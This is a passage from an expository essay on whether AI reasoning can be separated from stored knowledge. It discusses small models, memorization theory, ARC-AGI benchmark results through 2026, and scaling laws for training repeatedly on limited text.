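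But GPQA-Diamond tests reasoning as well as knowledge, and scores depend on more than size. Qwen3.5-4B, only slightly larger than VibeThinker-3B, scored 76.2. The previous VibeThinker, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 46.7, which *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) attributes partly to the limits of small models. Doubling the size and improving the training raised the score by 23.5 points, far more than would be expected from the extra room for facts. The table also shows clear gaps on OJBench, where obscure facts should matter little, so the small model had not caught up on the hardest checkable problems either.

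VibeThinker-3B shows that a small model can hold reasoning skill, but not that the skill can develop without a great deal of knowledge. Its pretraining covered a lot of text, and larger models wrote the solutions it learned from. Karpathy expects a core to come about in roughly this way, so this dependence counts against the idea that large models will become unnecessary but not against the core itself.

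### Why a learner may have to memorize rare cases

The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman gave a theoretical argument in 2020 that the most accurate learner sometimes has to memorize individual examples. He starts from the fact that many collections have a long tail, with a few common kinds of item and many rare ones.

Suppose a learner has seen 1,000 labeled photographs of birds, in which 200 species appear once and 80 appear twice. A formula I. J. Good published in 1953 estimates that the species seen once will make up 2 × 80 / 1,000, or 16%, of future photographs. The learner has only one example of each, so it can't work out what varies within the species. If it stores the photograph with its label, it has a fair chance of recognizing the next bird of that species. If it dismisses single sightings as noise, it will get most of that 16% wrong. Some of these photographs will have the wrong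 label, and the learner can't tell which ones, so an accurate learner will also memorize some mistakes.

This is unlike the cubic curve that overfitted four noisy readings. Those readings all belonged to one pattern, but an example in a long tail may be the only evidence about its kind.

Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later tested the argument on standard collections of images. They looked for training images that a network labels correctly only if it has trained on them, and found that removing these lowered accuracy on new images. They also found new images that networks labeled correctly largely because of one similar training image. Li cites similar evidence from language models, a 2023 study by Kandpal and colleagues, who found that accuracy on rare facts rose steadily with the logarithm of model size in one family of models.

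The argument applies to a learner that has to answer from stored examples, but those examples could be stored outside the learner. A birdwatcher with a good field guide can identify a species they have never seen. Likewise, a core with access to the 1,000 photographs could search for the most similar one if it could recognize which features matter. Feldman's result is therefore a strong reason to expect a core to do badly without its library, but a much weaker one when the core can consult it.

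### Does reasoning depend on stored knowledge?

Goedecke doubts that anyone can separate reasoning from facts so neatly. People learn a technique from concrete examples and can apply it more widely only after practice. If a model's skill consists partly of stored examples, removing them might remove the skill. Goedecke adds that larger models seem to have better abstractions. A small model asked about dogs may activate only a pattern for "dog", while a large one also activates patterns for broader concepts such as "animal" or "pet". If good reasoning needs these broad concepts and they don't fit in a small model, a core will always reason less well than a large model.

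Some of the best evidence on this comes from removing memorized material from a trained model. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, using OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They estimated how sharply the loss changes when the parameters shift in each of many directions. A direction the model uses to recite one passage has a small average effect, because it matters a great deal for that passage but hardly at all for other text, while a direction that serves a general skill has a moderate effect on nearly all text. The researchers therefore removed the directions with the smallest average effects.

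The edited model recited far less of its training text and got worse at answering factual questions from memory. But it could still answer them when given the relevant text, and its logical reasoning held up and in some cases improved. That is close to what Karpathy hopes for. The exception was arithmetic, which got worse along with factual recall. Arithmetic apparently depends on narrow, specialized parts of the network. A core may therefore need to keep memorized arithmetic, such as multiplication tables, even if it can do without historical facts.

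Reasoning and memory also interact while a model is answering. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested models that can answer with or without first writing out their reasoning. The questions were mostly simple and required no chain of deductions, but the models still answered more of them correctly when they reasoned first.

Gekhman and colleagues found two causes. One was the extra calculation. When they replaced the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with the words "Let me think" repeated many times, its accuracy on one set of questions was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% when it answered directly. The other was that the models recalled related facts before answering. Giving a short list of those facts to a model that was not allowed to reason restored most of the benefit. But when a model invented a related fact, it was more likely to get the final answer wrong.

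Li found a smaller effect. Reasoning before answering raised scores in 18 of 30 comparisons, and the average gain across all 30 was 2.3 points. It made no difference on the most obscure questions. Reasoning seems to help a model recall facts it has stored, but it can't supply facts the model never learned.

A core that stores few facts can recall fewer that would lead it to an answer, and it may invent some. But the list experiment suggests that the facts don't have to come from the model's own parameters, since putting them in the input also worked. A search engine could supply such a list, and its facts would probably be more reliable.

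### Larger models also reason for longer

Even if reasoning doesn't need many facts, it may still need many parameters. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, tested five models from DeepSeek's R1-Distill family, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. One task was to add up a list of whole numbers from 0 to 100, which takes no knowledge beyond basic arithmetic. For each model, the chance of a correct total fell roughly exponentially with the length of the list:

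p(n) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) · e^(−n/ν)

Here n is how many numbers the model must add, p₀ is its success rate for the shortest lists, and p∞ is its rate for very long ones. ν measures how long a list the model can typically handle, and was about 26 for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. If the success rate starts at 100% and falls toward zero, the smallest model would add 100 numbers correctly about 2% of the time, and the largest about 76% of the time.

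A model with the same chance of making a mistake at each number would show an exponential decline. On that assumption, the smallest model makes a mistake at about one number in 27 and the largest at about one in 364. Both can add, but the largest is more reliable, and over a long calculation small differences in reliability add up to a large difference in results.

Larger models could handle longer lists, but with diminishing returns. Doubling the number of parameters multiplied ν by only about 1.6, so a model nearly 47 times as large could handle a list about 14 times as long. Larger models also wrote about as many tokens as smaller ones to reach a correct answer.

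These results are a real problem for the claim that reasoning fits in a small core, but they cover only one family of models, which learned their reasoning by distillation. In addition to distillation, VibeThinker-3B had a great deal of reinforcement learning, which might have made it more reliable at each step. A core could also use a calculator for the addition, but a small model would still have to find its own mistakes in long arguments that no simple tool can check.

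Evidence from a wider range of models also suggests that greater size improves both knowledge and reasoning, though reasoning less regularly. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 open models on 24 tests, sorted by whether most questions call for recalling facts or for working something out. Within a family, larger models scored higher on knowledge fairly consistently. Reasoning scores rose less steadily, and often by less at the larger sizes. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, the 27-billion-parameter version scored far higher than the smallest one on knowledge but only modestly higher on reasoning. Telling the models to think step by step raised reasoning scores in 14 of the 16 but had no clear effect on knowledge scores.

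Wang and colleagues warn that they have not isolated the effect of size, because models of different sizes often differ in design and training data too. They also rescaled the scores so that the worst result on each ability counts as 0 and the best as 1, which makes it hard to compare the size of a gain in knowledge with that of a gain in reasoning. Multiple-choice tests can also overstate a model's ability. When they replaced the correct answer to a question with "none of the above", accuracy dropped sharply, even on some reasoning problems. Models probably answer some of the reasoning questions in such tests by recognizing a familiar answer.

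### Knowing what to look up

A model has to detect that it is missing something before it can look it up. A doctor who has never heard of a rare disease may treat the patient for a common one with similar symptoms and see no reason to look anything up. Language models have often failed in this way. Li reports that in May 2024 GPT-4o knew that a certain Chinese hacking contest existed but made up the names of its challenges. Even finding the right text may not be enough. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that models sometimes answer from memory even when the input contains the information they need.

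Small models with search have done very well when the question makes it obvious what to search for. In 2022, researchers at Meta built Atlas, an 11-billion-parameter model that retrieves passages before answering. After training on 64 example questions, it beat a 540-billion-parameter Google model by 3 percentage points on a standard test of factual questions. A year later, Mallen and colleagues found that retrieval helped most with little-known people and things, and that models without it remained competitive on famous ones.

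These tests involve older models and mostly single facts, and each question names the thing to search for. A better test of Karpathy's proposal would be a long task that depends on a fact not mentioned in it, such as a law that makes a business plan illegal. Xu and colleagues tested VibeThinker-3B without search, so their results don't show how much of the model's missing knowledge a library could supply.

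Looking things up also takes resources, which gives a rough way to decide how much a core should store. Suppose a 3-billion-parameter model could hold 154 million more facts by doubling in size, which would about double the computation needed for each token. Suppose also that each search makes the smaller model read 1,000 extra tokens. The larger model then uses less computation overall only if the extra facts save more than one search per 1,000 tokens of ordinary work. By this reasoning, a core should store the facts it needs all the time and leave the rest outside, which is close to what Karpathy recommends.

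A core's knowledge could then stop growing while its library continued to grow. Facts about new drugs and laws would go into the library, and the core would need retraining only when its basic knowledge or its methods became outdated. But somebody would still have to find the new facts and write them down, as with Bostrom's agent that relies on experts.

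## ARC-AGI: intelligence measured as efficient learning

A reasoning core would have to learn much of what it needs while working on a task, so it would be useful only if it learned quickly. The AI researcher François Chollet goes further and defines intelligence as efficient learning. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that developers can reach almost any level of skill at a single task by using unlimited training data or building the solution into the program. A chess program's strength is therefore weak evidence of how well it would learn anything else. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skill.

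### Knowledge as a cost

For systems that end up equally skilled at a task, a simplified version of Chollet's measure is

learning efficiency = difficulty of generalizing / (prior knowledge + experience)

The full version averages over many tasks. It counts only knowledge and experience relevant to each task, and it measures both as amounts of information. Suppose three programs learn a new card game equally well, and the difficulty of generalizing is 100.

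| Program | Relevant knowledge at the start | Information needed from play | Learning efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick beginner | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| Quick expert in similar games | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Slow expert in similar games | 15 | 185 | 0.5 |

The quick expert needs a third as much experience as the beginner, but this doesn't raise its score because it started with more knowledge. The slow expert knows as much as the quick expert and scores a tenth as high. Knowledge of history or medicine doesn't affect the programs' scores.

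A system that knows a great deal but learns slowly can therefore rank low even if it is skilled at everything it has trained for. It may still be the more useful system, since a hospital would rather have a program that already knows medicine than a faster learner that hasn't started learning it. Because the definition counts knowledge against a system, it doesn't settle how much knowledge a capable system needs. But a test based on it can show how well systems do when most of what they know is of little help.

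### The first two sets of puzzles

Chollet published such a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, with the 2019 paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and inside versus outside. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives the test's history. Chollet and Mike Knoop set up the Foundation, which runs a yearly contest. People need about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. They need about 300 seconds for one from ARC-AGI-2, a harder set from 2025 whose rules take several steps of reasoning.

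Stored knowledge alone has never been enough for these puzzles. According to the Foundation, language models that answer without reasoning step by step still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, despite years of growth in model size and training data. Models began to do well when they could work on a puzzle at length before answering. *Continual-ARC* (2026) cites results for the model Kimi K3 on 100 of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, of which it solved 16 at low reasoning effort, 45 at high effort and 55 at maximum effort. Its parameters were the same each time, so a difference in stored knowledge can't explain the improvement.

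Knowledge gained from practice on similar puzzles can also help. A developer can have a model invent such puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and then train on the reasoning that worked. The Foundation points out that after millions of these puzzles, a model has little left to work out when it meets a new one. It believes something like this has happened with leading models, intentionally or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6, which are the test's codes for those colors, although the prompt had mentioned neither the codes nor the test. This is good evidence that the model had trained on material about ARC-AGI, but it doesn't show how much the training raised the score.

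### Games with no instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the Foundation released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 simple video games. Each game has several levels, played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colors. The player has at most five keys and an undo button, and can click on a cell. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Nobody explains the rules or even the goal, so the player must discover both by trying things. The Foundation hides 110 of the games from developers, and it made these harder than the public ones and gave them mostly different mechanics.

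Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the Foundation considered only games that at least two of them finished on their first attempt. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means no more than this, and many individual testers failed. For each level, the human baseline is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. An AI system's score on a level it completes is

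level score = (human baseline / AI actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. A system that never finishes the level scores nothing. Later levels count for more because they combine what the player learned in earlier ones. A system that beats the baseline can earn a little extra on a level, but its total cannot exceed 100%. Only actions in the game count, so reasoning longer before an action does not lower the score.

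The formula penalizes exploring too much as well as exploring too little. Suppose someone who already knew the rules could finish a level in 15 actions, and the human baseline is 20. A system that works out the rules in 5 actions and then plays perfectly gets full marks. If it spends another 20 actions confirming the rules, it takes 40 in all and scores 25%. Like an agent that must pay for each test before making a decision, it does best to stop exploring once it understands the level well enough to win.

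This design limits what ARC-AGI-3 can reveal about the unlimited view. Every game ends, and nothing a player learns after winning can raise its score. A perfect score therefore shows that a system can quickly reach sufficient understanding of a small world, but the system might still benefit from further learning in a larger one.

### From below 1% to 99.9%

Scores rose quickly during 2026. The table gives results on hidden games under the Foundation's standard setup, which is the same for every company's models. The last column gives results with a provider adapter, which lets a model use the memory features its developer designed for it.

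| Time in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The March figure was the best of four leading models, and the May figure comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, about four times the previous record. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the December scores, which the Foundation released on December 4.

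GPT-6 Astra also learned from less experience than people did. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in a run with the adapter, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Leading models that worked out how a game functioned generally then played it about as efficiently as people, although the Foundation had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people even in the games they solved.

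The model's notes suggest that it managed this by reducing each game to a few rules and a shorthand for the current position. For example, the note "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" means that the player is at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. The model could use the rules to predict what its actions would do, which is close to what philosophers mean by understanding.

Whether the model was efficient overall depends on which resources one counts. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 in computing for 55 hidden games, or about $342 per game. The Foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted and $5 more for each one they solved. Chollet's formula has both prior knowledge and experience in the denominator, but the ARC-AGI-3 score measures only experience in the game. The Foundation chose unfamiliar games to try to make prior knowledge irrelevant.

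### Keeping track within a game

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% in July puzzled OpenAI, because the same model had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. In the company's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders blame much of the low score on the standard setup, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. The setup also dropped the oldest parts of the game's record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

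OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning and turned on compaction, which replaces a record that has grown too long with a summary. With these changes, the model's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on those games.

Accumulation evidently mattered a great deal, even on a test its designers built to exclude stored facts. But OpenAI reported no separate results for retained reasoning and compaction, which affect storage in different ways. Retained reasoning adds to the model's input, while compaction shortens the record but preserves more than dropping the oldest part would. Bigio and Sanders add that a nearly full input can itself make a model perform slightly worse. The model therefore seems to have benefited from keeping useful information rather than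 everything.

GPT-6 Astra's results support the same conclusion. Under the standard setup, its score depended heavily on how much it reasoned, rising from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with reasoning effort set to none. At that setting there was presumably little private reasoning to retain, so better handling of the game's history probably accounts for much of the gain. In games it solved under both setups, the model also used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter, probably because it didn't have to repeat earlier reasoning.

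Alexis Fox and colleagues at Duke University kept the whole record but stored it outside the model, which searches it with short programs it writes itself. Faisal reports that this approach won the Foundation's 2026 prize for the best paper. The Foundation had tried an early version with Claude Opus 4.6. In one game, the system raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1%, but in another the score stayed at 0%. The stored record apparently helped only when the model could also interpret it.

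*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, without internet access and on a single graphics processor. Its agents write down the rules they have confirmed, the hypotheses they have ruled out and any scripts worth reusing. During a game, they learn only through these files and the model's input, and the system never trains its parameters on the test games. DeepMind's AdA likewise learned each task in temporary memory while its parameters stayed fixed.

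The systems therefore needed to accumulate information, but only for as long as a game lasted. Whether that supports the unlimited view depends on how long real tasks last. A game takes most people under ten minutes, but a doctor may follow the same patient for thirty years, and the record could grow very large. The Fox team's design would keep the whole record and search it when necessary, while compaction would keep only a summary, which might omit a detail that becomes important later.

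### What the small systems knew

Very small systems can solve some of these puzzles, which suggests that success does not require broad knowledge. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, which won ARC Prize's paper award in 2025, has only about 7 million parameters. It drafts an answer grid and improves it a little with each pass through the same small network. It solved about 45% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 8% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. At 2 bits per parameter, the network could store less than 2 megabytes, and it contains no language and no facts about the world.

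It has learned only how to solve this kind of puzzle. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a similar small network that reached almost the same scores after an hour and a half of training on one graphics card. It was trained on about a thousand puzzles, including the example pairs from the test puzzles but not the answers. Vakde also notes that every concept needed in the test puzzles occurs in the training puzzles. The network has to combine these concepts in new ways, which is an achievement for such a small system, but it would be useless for anything other than grids.

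*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a system that solves puzzles without a neural network. It looks for the program that best compresses a puzzle's examples, so it prefers a short rule to a list of cases. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time on each. It still relies on knowledge, because Case and Danger gave it pattern-matchers for basic ideas about objects and shapes.

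A team from NVIDIA won the 2025 contest by scoring 24% on ARC-AGI-2 with a model of 4 billion parameters, but this compact system required a lot of preparation. The contest's time limit ruled out long reasoning, so the team did the hard reasoning beforehand, while preparing artificial training puzzles. The model then trained a little more on each test puzzle. Part of the score came from practice on similar tasks, which is roughly what Chollet had warned about in 2019.

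Model size alone doesn't determine the results. Faisal reports that a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard in 2026. It was about a fiftieth the size of NVIDIA's model, although the two models may not have been tested on the same hidden puzzles.

### Why the best systems are large

Among systems of published size, the larger ones still have the highest scores. Frieder's entry scored 87.22% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard with an open language model of 176 billion parameters. Contest entries must run within twelve hours on four modest graphics processors, without internet access. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, the model would need 352 gigabytes of memory, but the four processors have only 96 in total. To make it fit, Frieder removed some of the model's specialized subnetworks and stored most of the others at three bits per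 parameter. A model can evidently lose part of what it has stored and still solve most of these puzzles, though Frieder also trained it further to limit the damage.

The best entry, by Yi-Chia Chen (competing as Fields Model), scored 91.25% on the final hidden puzzles, and three other teams passed 85%. NVIDIA's system had scored 24.03% a year earlier. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that Chen's system ran offline, so it couldn't look anything up. Neither EconoTimes nor Faisal reports how large it was or what it trained on. The result therefore can't count as evidence for or against a small reasoning core until someone examines the code, which the contest requires winners to publish.

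Frieder's system also shows why knowledge still helps on a test that excludes facts. Its agents solve a grid puzzle by writing a program that carries out the suspected rule, running it on the examples and revising it when it fails. A model that had never learned to program could not do this. Knowing when universities were founded doesn't help with ARC-AGI, but programming, search and systematic testing are useful for nearly any task, and large models have learned all three from enormous amounts of text.

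The leading general models are among the most knowledgeable, but they also have more parameters and more training in reasoning, and they make fewer mistakes over long calculations. It is hard to tell which of these advantages matters. Learning more facts is unlikely to be the main reason the models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to over 60% in six months. They may well have learned more methods, and OpenAI may have trained GPT-6 Astra on large numbers of invented games, though ARC Prize did not report whether it had. Researchers could separate some of these explanations by testing one model on the hidden games before and after removing memorized facts, as Merullo and colleagues did for other tasks.

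The Foundation argued in April that AI reasoning depends on knowledge of the domain while human reasoning does not. The claim about people seems too strong, because the Foundation's human testers were adults with decades of experience with goals and moving objects, and many had presumably played video games. The claim about AI looks weaker now that models have mastered hidden games with unfamiliar mechanics. But both people and models brought a lot of general knowledge to these games, and nobody has shown how well either would do without it.

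ARC Prize describes the games as having fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike the real world, and does not consider GPT-6 Astra's score to be proof of general intelligence. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas and not only discovering rules that a designer has hidden. Such tasks could test the unlimited view more directly if solving one makes further discoveries possible.

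## Training repeatedly on the same text

Large language models learned much of what helps them with ARC-AGI, such as how to program, from text that people wrote. The supply of new text grows far more slowly than the computing power for learning from it. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) puts the growth of text on the web at no more than 10% a year. It estimates the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, after removing poor text and allowing for some repetition.

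The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. If computing grows fivefold each year and developers increase both equally, they need about 2.2 times as much text each year (the square root of 5). Starting from the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 3, they would reach 300 trillion in under four years. A developer who runs out of new text can still train a larger model, train on the same text several times, or do both. If learning has a proper limit, it should appear when the text stays fixed and only the amount of training on it grows.

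### The scaling law and its floor

A scaling law predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it trains on. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the standard one to more than 400 training runs in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, all of them new. E is a floor that the loss approaches but never reaches. The second term is the loss that comes from having too few parameters, and the third is the loss that comes from having too little text. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the original constants fitted the data poorly, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. They reconstructed 240 of the runs from a published graph and obtained

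L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For a model with 10 billion parameters, the first two terms come to 1.8172 + 0.1603 = 1.9775. The table shows what happens as the amount of text doubles.

| Tokens of new text | Data term | Loss | Improvement over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 billion | 0.328 | 2.305 | – |
| 50 billion | 0.254 | 2.232 | 0.073 |
| 100 billion | 0.197 | 2.175 | 0.057 |
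| 200 billion | 0.153 | 2.131 | 0.044 |
| 400 billion | 0.119 | 2.096 | 0.034 |

Each doubling of the training text removes about 22% of the data term in the loss. The last doubling takes eight times as much new text as the first and lowers the loss by less than half as much, so the reduction per added token is about a seventeenth as large. Unlimited text would lower this model's loss only to 1.9775, and any further reduction would need more parameters.

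The loss has a floor above zero because even an ideal predictor can't be certain which word a writer will choose next. A loss of 1.8172 means giving the right token a typical probability of about 16%, compared with about 12% for the model in the last row.

Even with a gap that small, the model may still be far from the limit of its ability. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a hard problem, and a model raises its probability for those tokens from 1% to 90%. It now usually succeeds where it nearly always failed, but its average loss falls by only 0.00045, less than a seventieth of the drop from the last doubling. Still, lower loss usually brings more ability. Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla with the same amount of computing as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla had a lower loss and correctly answered 67.6%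 of a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

The estimated floor also depends partly on how the model is trained. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 1.84 for one collection of web text and 1.69 for a more heavily filtered one. Changing only one training setting raised the estimate for the first collection to 2.05, even though the text was no less predictable. The floor applies only to predicting text and doesn't limit what a system can learn in other ways, such as by trial and error.

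### When more training makes a model worse

The standard law assumes that every token is new. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when text is scarce but computing is not. Its models trained on only 200 million tokens of web text, about 1/75,000 of what Llama 3 trained on, and were evaluated by their loss on held-out text. For a 300-million-parameter model, extra passes through the text lowered the loss at first and then raised it, because the model had begun to overfit. Larger models helped little. Even with the best number of passes for each size, a 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than a 600-million-parameter one. The lowest loss reached by adjusting the number of passes and the model size was 3.75.

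They then increased the weight decay, which pulls the parameters toward zero. At every training step, the program adjusts each parameter to improve the predictions and also shrinks it by a small fraction. A parameter stays far from zero only if enough of the text keeps pushing it there, so the model learns patterns that run through the whole text but mostly doesn't memorize the quirks of single passages.

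The cubic curve that overfitted four noisy readings shows the effect on a small scale. Its equation, centered on the middle of the readings, is y = 5 + b(x − 2.5) + c(x − 2.5)² + d(x − 2.5)³. Suppose the fitting procedure minimizes the total squared error plus λ(b² + c² + d²), which penalizes large coefficients. The true value at x = 5 is 10.

| Strength of the pull (λ) | Average squared error on the four readings | Prediction at x = 5 | Distance from the truth |
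|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5.0 | 15.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | −0.6 | 10.6 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 8.9 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.09 | 6.9 | 3.1 |

With λ = 1, the cubic predicts almost as well as the straight line, although it still has four adjustable numbers. With λ = 100, the pull flattens the curve so much that it underfits.

Language model developers commonly set weight decay to 0.1. Kim and colleagues found that 0.8 worked best on their text for a model with 150 million parameters, and that 3.2, about 30 times the usual setting, worked best for their two largest models. With these values, every increase in size once again lowered the loss. They extrapolated that an infinitely large model would reach a loss of 3.43.

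### Averaging several models

Kim and colleagues got better results by training several models separately on the same text, each with a different random starting point and text order. To predict a token, they averaged the logarithms of the models' probabilities and rescaled the result so that the probabilities summed to 1.

Averaging the models' log-probabilities helps when the models make different mistakes. Suppose the right token is "cat", and two models both give it a probability of 0.5. The first gives 0.4 to "dog" and 0.1 to "cow", and the second does the reverse. Averaging the logarithms of two probabilities gives the logarithm of the square root of their product, so "cat" gets 0.5 and the other two get 0.2 each. These add up to 0.9, and rescaling them to add up to 1 raises "cat" to about 0.56. If both models had given 0.4 to "dog" and 0.1 to "cow", averaging would have changed nothing.

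Averaging the outputs of three models with 300 million parameters each gave a lower loss than the 3.43 that Kim and colleagues had predicted for a single model of unlimited size. Large groups worked best when each member made more passes over the data and had less weight decay than would be best for a single model. Each member then overfits more, but the members' errors seem to differ enough to cancel.

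The estimated loss for a group of infinitely many models of infinite size is 3.17, which ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much text to match. Nobody can build such a group, but the best one the team trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, matched ordinary training on 3.75 times as much text. The method also worked on mathematics. Eight models, which started from an existing model with 3 billion parameters and trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, scored 40.6% on three tests when combined by averaging. A model trained in the usual way on the full 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%.

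Most of the gain can be kept without the extra parameters. Kim and colleagues had a group of eight models generate text, then trained a single 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original. It kept 83% of the group's advantage. Even when the generated text came from just one model of the same size, the new model outperformed the one that generated it. The original text and the model size were unchanged, so the new model evidently made better use of the same information.

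### How many passes are worthwhile

Lovelace and colleagues measured the harm from repetition directly, using models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters and up to 16 passes. They kept the standard law, counted repeated tokens as if they were new, and added a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form, the penalty is

P · R · N/U

where R is the number of passes after the first, N is the number of parameters and U is the number of different tokens in the text. P measures how prone a training method is to overfitting. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut P from 0.0231 to 0.0071, or by about 70%. The table applies their fitted constants to a model with 250 million parameters and 100 million tokens of text.

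| Passes | Predicted loss, usual weight decay | Predicted loss, strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.96 | 3.91 |
| 4 | 3.71 | 3.61 |
| 8 | 3.68 | 3.45 |
| 16 | 3.94 | 3.42 |

With the usual weight decay, 16 passes are hardly better than two. With strong weight decay, the loss is lowest after 12 or 13 passes, at about 3.41, and has barely risen by the 16th. But strong weight decay is a poor choice when text is plentiful, because in single-pass runs it gave a higher loss at every computing budget Lovelace and colleagues compared.

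*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compared repeated text with new text in models with 23 million to 361 million parameters. A second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as the same amount of new text. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of new ones after four or five passes in models with few training tokens per parameter, and after about ten in those with many. Larger models tolerated less repetition of a fixed text. In separate tests with 1 billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Going through one portion of the text several times before moving on gave much worse results than spreading the repeats out.

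These numbers depend heavily on the rest of the training method. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) varied the batch size, which is how many stretches of text the program averages over before it adjusts the parameters. Smaller batches make the adjustments noisier, which probably makes it harder to fit the quirks of particular passages. Min tested models with 153 million, 474 million and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 3 billion tokens. With 1 billion tokens, all three did best with batches of about 64 stretches, while comparable models normally use 512 or more. Cutting the batch from 512 to 64 lowered the largest model's loss from 3.124 to 2.977 and raised the number of passes that worked best from 8 to 20. For the smallest model, tuning the batch size raised that number from 40 to 112.

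Batches could also be too small. The largest model fitted its training text more closely with 16 stretches per batch than with 64, but it predicted new text less well. Near the best batch size, changing the weight decay made little difference, so the thirtyfold increase that Kim and colleagues needed is not always necessary.

Min also rearranged the documents into new stretches on each pass and applied weight decay to the parameters that represent individual tokens. These and a few related changes raised the best number of passes to 32 for the largest model and 240 for the smallest. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) hid random tokens in the text during part of the training, and estimated that this was as good as having 1.3 times as much text.

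### Errors that rise and then fall

Researchers had already found that error can rise and then fall again. The traditional view was that error on new examples follows a U as a model gains parameters, falling while the model is too simple and rising once it begins to fit noise. Yet neural networks that fitted every training example exactly often predicted new ones well. To explain this, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) described a pattern they called "double descent" in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. Error peaks around the point where a model has just enough parameters to fit every training example, then falls again as the model grows further. Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues reported the same pattern in deep networks in *Deep Double Descent: Where Bigger Models and More Data Hurt* (2019).

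A cubic has four adjustable numbers, just enough to fit four readings exactly. Only one cubic passes through all four, even if it has to bend sharply to do so. A model with many more parameters can fit the same readings in countless ways, and training tends to find one with fairly small parameters, which usually bends less.

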